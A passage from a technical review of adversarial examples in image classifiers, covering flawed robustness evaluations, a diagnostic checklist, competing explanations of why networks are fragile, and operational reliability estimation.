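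AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below some other score, and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat". Suppose "cat" starts at 5, "dummy cat" at 3 and "dog" at 1. The attack lowers "cat" to 2 and raises "dummy cat" to 4. By the attack's own measure it has succeeded, but the final answer is still "cat". For a real error, "dog" or some other class has to beat both outputs:

$$\max(z_{\text{cat}},\ z_{\text{dummy cat}}) - \max_{\text{other}} z < 0$$

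This quantity has only moved from 4 to 3.

In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) lower both scores together, giving more weight to the higher one. They tested the attack on defended CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training method behind the defence | Unchanged images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
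| MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

DAWA surpassed AutoAttack's final result against the first network within three steps, so AutoAttack did not fall short for lack of computing. That network scored 29.52%, which makes it less robust than the one Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, which still scored 44% at the same perturbation budget after years of attacks.

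A tester can avoid this mistake by treating the translation back to ten classes as part of the model and taking the larger score of each pair before computing any loss, so that the attack has the right target. Yu and colleagues got better results with a smooth weighting of the two scores than with a hard switch between them, but even the hard switch would have exposed the problem.

### Robust, or only hard to optimise against?

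Masking doesn't require an unusual architecture. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label, receives a reward if the guess is right, and makes half of its guesses at random. On CIFAR-10, they compared a six-layer network trained this way with one trained normally.

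| Test | Normal training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Auto-PGD with the usual loss | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| After Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| PGD images made on the normal network | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| PGD images made on the reinforcement-learning network | 48.45% | 48.84% |

The normal network scores higher under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, so the attacks probably used different budgets. That makes it safer to compare the two networks within each row than to compare scores across rows. The gap between the networks is 51 points under PGD, about one point under Auto-PGD, and less than half a point under Square Attack.

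The 55.77% should have raised suspicion on its own. An L2 budget of 7.0 allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 32 brightness levels each. Even the undefended network kept 5% accuracy at that budget, which suggests that the attack was not at full strength against either network.

The last two rows show that PGD failed against the network trained with plain reinforcement learning. That network kept 48.84% accuracy on images made with its own gradients but only 8.29% on images made with the other network's, so it had errors that PGD missed. Zou and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and their measurements suggest why. On the normal network, successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network it was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. This happens when PGD's steps are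 too large. Auto-PGD shortens them, which may be why the advantage disappeared.

Reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training is harder to judge. The combined network scored 32.41% after Square Attack, against 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so this gain is more likely to be real. But the comparison is weak because both networks learned from single-step FGSM examples. The combined network also scored much lower on images made with the adversarially trained network's gradients (22.56%) than on images made with its own (46.91%), so PGD still misses errors when it uses the combined network's gradients. An attack designed for this kind of training could lower its score further.

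### A diagnostic procedure

Many of these failures leave signs that a tester can look for before trusting a good score. Athalye and colleagues list five: one-step attacks beat many-step ones, closed-box attacks beat open-box ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size still fail on some images, random sampling finds errors that gradients miss, and allowing larger perturbations does not produce more errors. The checks below include these five and others drawn from the cases above, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

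| Check | Result to expect | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same attack code on a similar network with no defence | Accuracy close to 0% at the usual budget | Look for a bug or bad settings in the attack |
| Classify each unchanged image ten times | The same answer every time | Average the gradient over random draws (EOT) |
| Count the zeros in the input gradient, then divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the attack | Few zeros, and about the same accuracy each time | Use a loss on the logits, and BPDA for any step that blocks the gradient |
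| Compare FGSM with PGD | PGD breaks at least as many images | Change the step size and add random starts |
| Raise the budget in stages to half the pixel range | Accuracy falls steadily, to no more than the share of the most common class | Treat every earlier score as unreliable |
| Double the steps, add restarts and try several step sizes | Accuracy falls by a point or less | Continue until it settles, then try another loss |
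| Try 100,000 random changes on each image that survived | No errors | Replace the gradient search or smooth the gradient |
| Run Square Attack, and try images that fool another model | Fewer errors than PGD finds, and hardly any new ones | Assume that the gradients are masked |
| Take the images on which the attack reached its own goal and read the product's final output | A wrong answer every time | Rewrite the loss to match the final output |

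The half-range check works because a budget of half the pixel range is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. A model without randomness always assigns that grey image the same class, so with ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 10%. The designers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40%, which was impossible, but they took the downward slope of their accuracy curve as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

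If the model passes these checks, the tester runs AutoAttack. Someone who has read the model's code should then design an attack specifically for that model, starting with plain gradient descent on the whole system and adding complications only where that fails.

A sound result changes little at this last stage. For example, when Tramèr and colleagues tested asymmetrical adversarial training, they doubled the steps of their final attack and used ten restarts, and accuracy fell by only one more point. They had also found nothing in the design likely to mask gradients, so they thought the true accuracy was unlikely to be much lower. If the developers later change the model, testers must adapt the attack, because one built for the old version may fail on the new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

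## What the errors show about why models are fragile

If checks rule out a faulty attack, an adversarial example is a real error, but the attack doesn't reveal what caused it. Researchers have proposed several causes: excess linearity, reliance on faint patterns in the training data, overfitting, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. The cause matters to developers because better training might fix overfitting, but a model that depends on faint patterns may lose accuracy when it stops using them.

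### Tests of the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear, which lets many tiny changes add up. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the assumption behind this argument in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), using an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a piecewise-linear network along a straight line between two inputs. For example, a unit that computes max(0, u − 1) is flat until u reaches 1 and then rises steadily, so a line from u = 0 to u = 2 crosses two pieces.

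Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many linear pieces of the network. If the network were strictly linear around the image, both would lie on the same piece. The FGSM direction also crossed more pieces per unit of distance than a random direction did. On one of their two datasets, the median ratio for normally trained networks was 1.36, so these networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

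The number of linear pieces alone is weak evidence of nonlinearity, since neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. But the gradients along the FGSM line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks also had up to five times fewer pieces than normal ones, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that models are fragile because they are too linear.

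These results refute the strict version of the explanation but not a weaker one, in which small changes can still add up to an error even if the best direction shifts along the way. More curvature does not always make a model more robust, though. In a 2026 study, Yu and colleagues varied the maximum curvature of the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) during adversarial training. Robust accuracy peaked at a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10 and fell on either side of that range. This evidence is indirect, because they attribute the fall to how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, not as the pixels change.

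### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With the label $y$ written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change:

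$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose every photograph of a cat contains a faint pattern one brightness level above its surroundings, and every photograph of a dog contains the same pattern one level below. The pattern identifies the animal perfectly, but an attack that can change each pixel by 2 levels can turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern. If the ears are 30 levels above their surroundings in cats and 30 below in dogs, the same attack can only weaken that signal from 30 to 28. Ordinary training encourages a model to use both features because both predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call the faint pattern a useful, non-robust feature.

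Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such features.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image, and use PGD to alter the image until the classifier chooses that class.
3. Give the altered image the wrong class as its label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test it on normal, unaltered images with their correct labels.

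For CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version, the wrong class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog".

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from nine broad ImageNet classes |
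|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would label a new cat "deer" and get nearly everything wrong, so it must have learned something from the faint changes that also helps it recognise real deer. It chose the next class in the list, as a network that had learned from the visible shapes would, on only 16.2% of test images.

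As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with an adversarially trained classifier, which small changes rarely fool. The new network then scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible shapes.

They also tried to remove the fragile features by rebuilding each training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responded to. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It classified 21.9% of images correctly under an L2 attack of size 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training.

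### Criticisms and replies

The random-label result is partly an artefact. When PGD pushes a picture towards "frog", it may also make the picture slightly more frog-like in ways a person could see. Because the labels are otherwise random, even a slight hint like this is useful for a model to learn. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear model on the altered images using only ten features he could prove were robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images. The same method reached only 6.8% with the shifted-label set, which is below chance, so the shifted-label experiment is the more reliable of the two.

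Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack lowers the loss for a wrong class on one network while also lowering the loss for the correct class on ten others:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \text{loss}(f,\,x+\delta,\,\text{wrong class}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\text{loss}(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,\text{correct class})$$

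The attack still fooled its target 98.6% of the time under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. But a new network trained on shifted-label images made with this attack scored only 2.5% on the correct labels, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on images made with plain PGD.

He also built a dataset where overfitting is clearly to blame. Every image is almost all black or all white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule tolerates changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet18, a common type of image network, reached 99.9% accuracy on the training set by memorising the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction for almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

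Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these findings in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They had argued that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because ordinary attacks also exploit real patterns in the data. That reply seems fair, though readers could easily take the stronger claim from the title of their original paper.

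Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind of error is in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They first repeated the mislabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. They then trained four siblings of the attacked network, identical except for their random starting weights, and measured how much each successful attack changed the siblings' average output. A score of 0 means the output did not change, and 1 means it changed as much as it would between two ordinary images, one from each class. They call attacks with very low scores bugs. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

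| L-infinity budget | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Hardly any of the normal network's errors were specific to it at the usual benchmark budget of 8/255, but most were at 1/255. A tester who chooses a tiny budget to match the sensor's precision is therefore likely to find a different kind of fault from the one that benchmark results describe. The measure relies on the assumption that whatever changes the sibling networks' output is a real feature of the data, so it can't prove that assumption.

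The robustified dataset has held up less well. In Crawford and colleagues' version, a network trained on it kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that the network again relied on fragile features, even though its training images came from a robust model. Removing such features from a dataset is evidently harder than the original experiment suggested.

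In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also question how useful the fragile features are. They used these features to train models with methods that don't need labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of each model, as a fraction of its accuracy after training on natural images. For CIFAR-10, the worst result across four training methods was 0.307 for fragile features and 0.791 for robust ones. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, and other methods may have fragile features of their own. The shortcuts are still just as much of a problem for someone testing an ordinary classifier.

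The features may also be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Noise and the distance to the nearest error

The geometric explanation starts from errors under random noise. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image, and suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at an L2 distance $d$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has, and the model errs when it exceeds $d$. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Turning this around gives

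$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% error rate under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, where pixels range from 0 to 1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

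The same formula gives the distances for much lower error rates.

| Error rate in noise of σ = 0.1 | L2 distance to the nearest error | Change per value if spread evenly, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 2.8 |

The noise in this table has a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels. A model that failed on only one in a billion images with this noise would still misclassify some image within about 3 levels per value of the original. With this many dimensions, the nearest error moves away only slowly as the error rate under noise falls.

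The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from it. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most, and its errors were somewhat further away than predicted. With noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, one ImageNet photograph was classified as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong class at only 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error can't be used to work out how close the others are.

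The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption that the boundary is flat, but it applies to typical noisy images, not the clean image they came from. If a model's error rate in the noise is $\mu$, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from an error. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. For clean images, the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error is only a pattern that many networks follow. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception because it resists small adversarial changes better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise.

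Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original inputs than one would expect from the networks' error rates in noise. This is convincing for the networks they measured, but it doesn't explain why those networks make errors in noise. They may do so because they rely on faint patterns that noise can hide, so the geometric and feature explanations are compatible.

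### Why errors carry over to other models

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that some adversarial examples fool networks other than the one they were made for. Nakkiran measured this under stricter conditions. He attacked one ResNet18 with ten steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class, then ran the resulting images through a new ResNet18 trained from different random starting weights. He counted a transfer only if the new network predicted that same wrong class.

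| Attack | L-infinity budget 8/255: fools the target | Fools the new network | L2 budget 2.5: fools the target | Fools the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 99.3% | 1.7% |

If the new network had misclassified every image and picked at random among the nine wrong classes, it would have matched the chosen class about 11% of the time. It matched 52.1% of the time, so the two networks shared specific weaknesses. In the second row, Nakkiran avoided these shared weaknesses almost completely and still fooled the target, so the target also had weaknesses that the new network did not share.

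Both networks had the same design, which might have been the common factor. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. They separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of each design. The designs that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool. This fits the idea that errors transfer when two models learn the same fragile features from similar data. Nakkiran's examples fit it too, since they didn't transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

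A more recent explanation is that features inside the network interfere with each other. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features overlap. For example, if three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, fully activating one lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. If feature A is fully active, an attacker who raises B and C by only 0.2 each lowers the reading for A from 1 to 0.8 without changing A in the input.

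Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used this geometry to calculate the best attack on small artificial networks. With 90 classes packed into 30 dimensions, PGD's changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the calculated ones. As the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Similar training data tends to produce similar arrangements, which would explain why separately trained models share weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in image classifiers, most of which had a bottleneck added to force the packing. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile, and other causes can do so without it.

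A second network trained on similar data is a poor independent check on the first. Even when an adversarial example fools the first network but not the second, the result isn't reassuring, because the second may have its own errors just as close to the original input.

### The cost in normal accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. In Crawford and colleagues' 2026 experiments, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images from 94.1% to 87.8%. The error rate on unchanged images roughly doubled, from 5.9% to 12.2%, which is a serious drawback for a product that may never be attacked.

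The feature explanation accounts for the lower accuracy of robust models, because fragile patterns can help predict the label and a model that ignores them has less information to use. But robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple two-class problem where one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training produces a fragile classifier that is just as accurate. People recognise most photographs without being misled by tiny changes, so the visible information is probably enough, in principle, for a model to be both accurate and robust.

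Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained face-recognition networks to favour non-robust features so that an attacker could not use the network to reconstruct recognisable faces from its training data. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5% on one network. The networks were more accurate than those with rival privacy defences, but also more vulnerable to adversarial examples. A developer could therefore deliberately make a model more fragile to protect privacy, and a robustness test alone would not reveal that reason.

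When a model is made robust, most of the loss in normal accuracy may come from giving up fragile features rather than from removing bugs. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. It raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and greatly reduced the share of bugs, and they cite earlier work in which it did not lower normal accuracy. But changing the features themselves still took an average of only about 3 brightness levels, as in the normal network, compared with 13 after adversarial training.

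Researchers have not settled whether larger networks or more data would stop adversarial training from lowering accuracy on normal images. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training made small artificial networks represent fewer features. They suggest that the training lowers accuracy by using up capacity. If so, a larger network should lose less. Their evidence from a full-sized image network is indirect, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition there. Yu and colleagues found that a wider network was more robust than a ResNet-18 after the same adversarial training, but that result concerns accuracy under attack, not the accuracy lost on normal images.

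The argument for more data is that models overfit. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones. More data often narrows a gap like that. It would help less when a model relies on a pattern that really does predict the label in every new photograph, because the pattern would also hold in a larger dataset. Scale and data will probably reduce the loss of accuracy, but the 2025 and 2026 results give no good reason to expect it to disappear.

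### What a single error establishes

A confirmed adversarial example proves that a nearby failure exists, but finding its cause takes further tests. If new networks trained on the same data make the same mistake, the likely cause is a shared feature. Another test is whether the wrong label survives small random changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied the slight crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of examples built not to transfer to other networks went back to the correct label.

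The error's distance doesn't determine how often it will occur either. Suppose PGD finds the nearest error on a CIFAR-10 image at an L2 distance of 0.5, and the boundary there is flat. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would cause an error about once in 160 images. At 0.1, the rate would fall to once in 3.5 million. At 2 brightness levels, which is closer to the noise of a decent camera, errors would practically never occur. If the error region were a thin sliver instead of a half-space, even the rate of one in 160 would be far too high. These estimates also cover only random noise, whereas a shadow or a smear on the lens changes many neighbouring pixels together.

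*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared adversarial errors with ordinary ones on an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also found hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted the attack to images that the task could actually produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and most of the rest were near the boundary. The figure may be quite different for photographs, because nobody can specify which images could occur in the real world.

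## Whether worst-case errors predict errors in ordinary use

PGD can find an error near almost every image that a fragile model gets right. The same model may still make few mistakes in ordinary use, where inputs aren't chosen to cause errors. To predict how often users will encounter an error, a tester also has to know which inputs are likely.

### Hunting for faults and estimating reliability

Software engineers distinguish debug testing from operational testing. Debug testing looks for inputs that make a program fail, so that developers can fix it. Operational testing runs the program on inputs typical of its use to estimate how often it fails. FGSM and PGD are tools for debug testing. Debug testing is more useful when it finds more failures, whereas an operational test should find failures only as often as users would.

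Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* that neural networks need operational testing because a statistical model always gets some inputs wrong, and a developer can learn little from one wrong answer about how to repair the model. They add that a model's accuracy is only meaningful for a particular setting. In their example, a hospital buys a model from a foreign supplier to read MRI scans and has to check it on local patients and machines. The hospital can easily collect scans, but it may need a biopsy to label one.

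If the model gets 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen scans right, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues matched the precision of random sampling with about half as many labels by choosing inputs whose outputs in the network's last hidden layer were representative of the whole collection. Like PGD, this method requires access to the model's internals, but it uses them to pick typical inputs rather than to build adversarial ones. A simpler method, which sorts inputs by the model's confidence, worked well when the model suited its new setting. It worked badly when the model did not, which is when the hospital most needs the estimate.

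### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space of inputs into $m$ regions and write the expected error rate as

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the model's error rate there. Suppose a road-sign classifier meets three kinds of image.

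| Kind of image | Share of use | Error rate | Errors per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.01% | 90 |
| Night | 9.999% | 0.2% | 200 |
| Dense smoke | 0.001% | 50% | 5 |
| All | 100% | 0.0295% | 295 |

A tester looking for errors would find them most often in smoke, where the classifier gets half the images wrong. But removing all of those errors lowers the total only from 295 to 290, or by 1.7%. Halving the error rate at night lowers the total from 295 to 195, or by about a third.

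Smoke could still deserve attention. If an error in smoke does a hundred times as much harm as any other error, smoke accounts for nearly two thirds of the expected harm. The number of images also matters. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 108,000 an hour, so at these rates the classifier would make an error in smoke about once every two hours on average. In practice the errors would come in bursts, because neighbouring frames are alike.

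The formula also holds only if nobody is choosing the inputs. Someone who sets off smoke bombs beside the road changes the profile, and the error rate is 50% while the smoke lasts. A security tester therefore can't dismiss a region of inputs because it is rare.

### Operational adversarial examples

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, proposed searching for errors that users are likely to meet. They call these operational adversarial examples, which must be likely to occur in use as well as realistic. A photograph of a road sign under volcanic ash is realistic, but drivers in most countries will never see such a sign. They cite a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken 5,000 years of normal use to show up, so finding them would do very little for users.

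Their plan has five steps:

1. Learn the operational profile and build a dataset that follows it.
2. Pick starting images that are both common in use and likely to be near an error.
3. Search around each one with the gradient, but keep the changes natural.
4. Retrain the model on the errors found.
5. Estimate its reliability, and go back to step 2 if it falls short of the target.

The paper's proposed method keeps the gradient because sampling inputs purely by the profile finds few errors. It leaves out deliberate attackers because their behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution. The paper is a research plan and contains no experiments.

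In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode images and rebuild them, to compress each image to a code of a few numbers. They estimate how densely the training images cluster around each code, multiply that density by a quick measure of vulnerability, and start with the images that score highest. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates changed images without using gradients, then searches for errors. Once it has found some, it looks for versions that differ less from the original image.

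Their choice of starting images produced a result relevant to whether worst-case errors predict errors in ordinary use. They estimated the chance that a random point within the budget is an error, and compared it with what PGD found. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The typical chances are geometric means, calculated on the assumption that the paper's logarithms are natural.

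| Starting images | Typical chance that a random point is an error | Share of images near which PGD found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Common and vulnerable | about 1 in 12 | 100% |

The chance of a random error differs by a factor of about 80,000 between the two groups, but PGD succeeds equally often on both. At this budget, PGD's success rate therefore can't be used to predict which images are prone to random errors.

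The genetic search itself is less convincing. Starting from the same vulnerable images, both it and PGD found an error near every CIFAR-10 image, but the genetic search took about 12 minutes and PGD took 10 seconds. On MNIST, the genetic search succeeded for 67.6% of the images, compared with 78.5% for PGD. Its changed images stayed closer to the originals on a standard measure of image quality, and Huang and colleagues treat this closeness as a stand-in for how likely a change is.

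A faint change to an image can be rarer than a large one. Shadows fall across signs every day and alter thousands of pixels by a large amount, while any particular faint pattern of noise will practically never occur.

For adversarially trained networks, the genetic search found errors near 86.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while PGD found them near only 45.5%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the genetic search started from vulnerable images and PGD started from random ones. Some of the PGD runs were also weak. On MNIST, PGD found errors near 1.4% of images and FGSM near 3.3%, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. PGD's ten steps of 2/255 add up to 0.078, less than the budget of 0.1.

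Huang and colleagues then retrained networks on the errors each method had found. These are the results for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the networks originally got 94.9% of ordinary test images right.

| Examples used for retraining | Source | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on new adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | PGD | 93.3% | 46.4% |
| 500 | Genetic search | 93.9% | 51.2% |
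| 5,000 | PGD | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| 5,000 | Genetic search | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | PGD | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| 50,000 | Genetic search | 80.6% | 91.3% |

The last column favours the genetic search, because the new adversarial examples follow the same idea of a likely change as the search does. The column before it is more worrying, because the error rate on ordinary images rose from 5.1% to 19.4% with 50,000 examples from the genetic search. The retrained network would make far more mistakes in use than the original unless adversarial examples make up a substantial share of real inputs.

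### Estimating reliability from many small regions

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a method for the last step of the plan, estimating reliability, on a public challenge from Siemens in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes.

1. **Divide the inputs into cells** so small that all points in a cell should have the same right answer. The closest points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
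2. **Estimate each cell's probability.** Kernel density estimation puts a smooth bump on every recorded input $X_j$ and adds the bumps up. In one dimension, with $n$ inputs, a bump of shape $K$ and a width of $h$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Op}}(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

3. **Estimate each cell's error rate** by drawing random points in the cell and comparing the model's answers with the cell's label. If the cell contains recorded data, the label comes from them. If it is empty, the label is whatever the model answers most often there. A cell that contains data from both classes gets an error rate of 100%, to be cautious.
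4. **Multiply and add**, using the formula for $\lambda$, and carry the uncertainty of the estimates through to the total.

For images, there are far too many cells to test them all, so they estimated the profile on compressed images and tested only the most probable cells.

| Data | Error rate on the test set | Average over cells | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
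| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raises the estimate in the Siemens example because the errors lie along the boundary between the classes, where the data are also dense. On MNIST, it cuts the estimate to about a third of the unweighted value.

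The difference from the test error is harder to explain. The method assumes that the recorded data follow the operational profile. If they do, the error rate on a random test set is already an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, and the two figures should roughly agree. For the sparse points they differ by a factor of almost ten. A likely cause is the labelling of empty cells. If a model is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong predictions win the vote that sets the cell's label, so no errors are counted there. The gap is smallest for the dense points, which is consistent with this explanation.

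For images the estimates err in the other direction, probably because the method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which uses a later version of the method, gives the cell radius for CIFAR-10 as 0.1 of the brightness range. Inputs spread evenly over such a cell are images with random noise of up to 25 brightness levels added to every pixel value, and few cameras produce such noise. The radius for MNIST is 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues turned about a fifth of digits into different digits with changes of that size, so the points in a cell don't always have the same correct label either.

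The published confidence bounds should also be read with caution. For the Siemens example, the paper's formula and the stated variance of 0.000004 give an upper bound of about 0.88%, but the table lists 0.4899%. Either the variance column holds standard deviations or the calculation left out a square root.

### Where the profile comes from, and where it is weak

The profile is easier to estimate than the error rate in that it needs no labels. A developer can estimate it from logs from earlier products, simulations and expert judgement, and can update the estimate after release.

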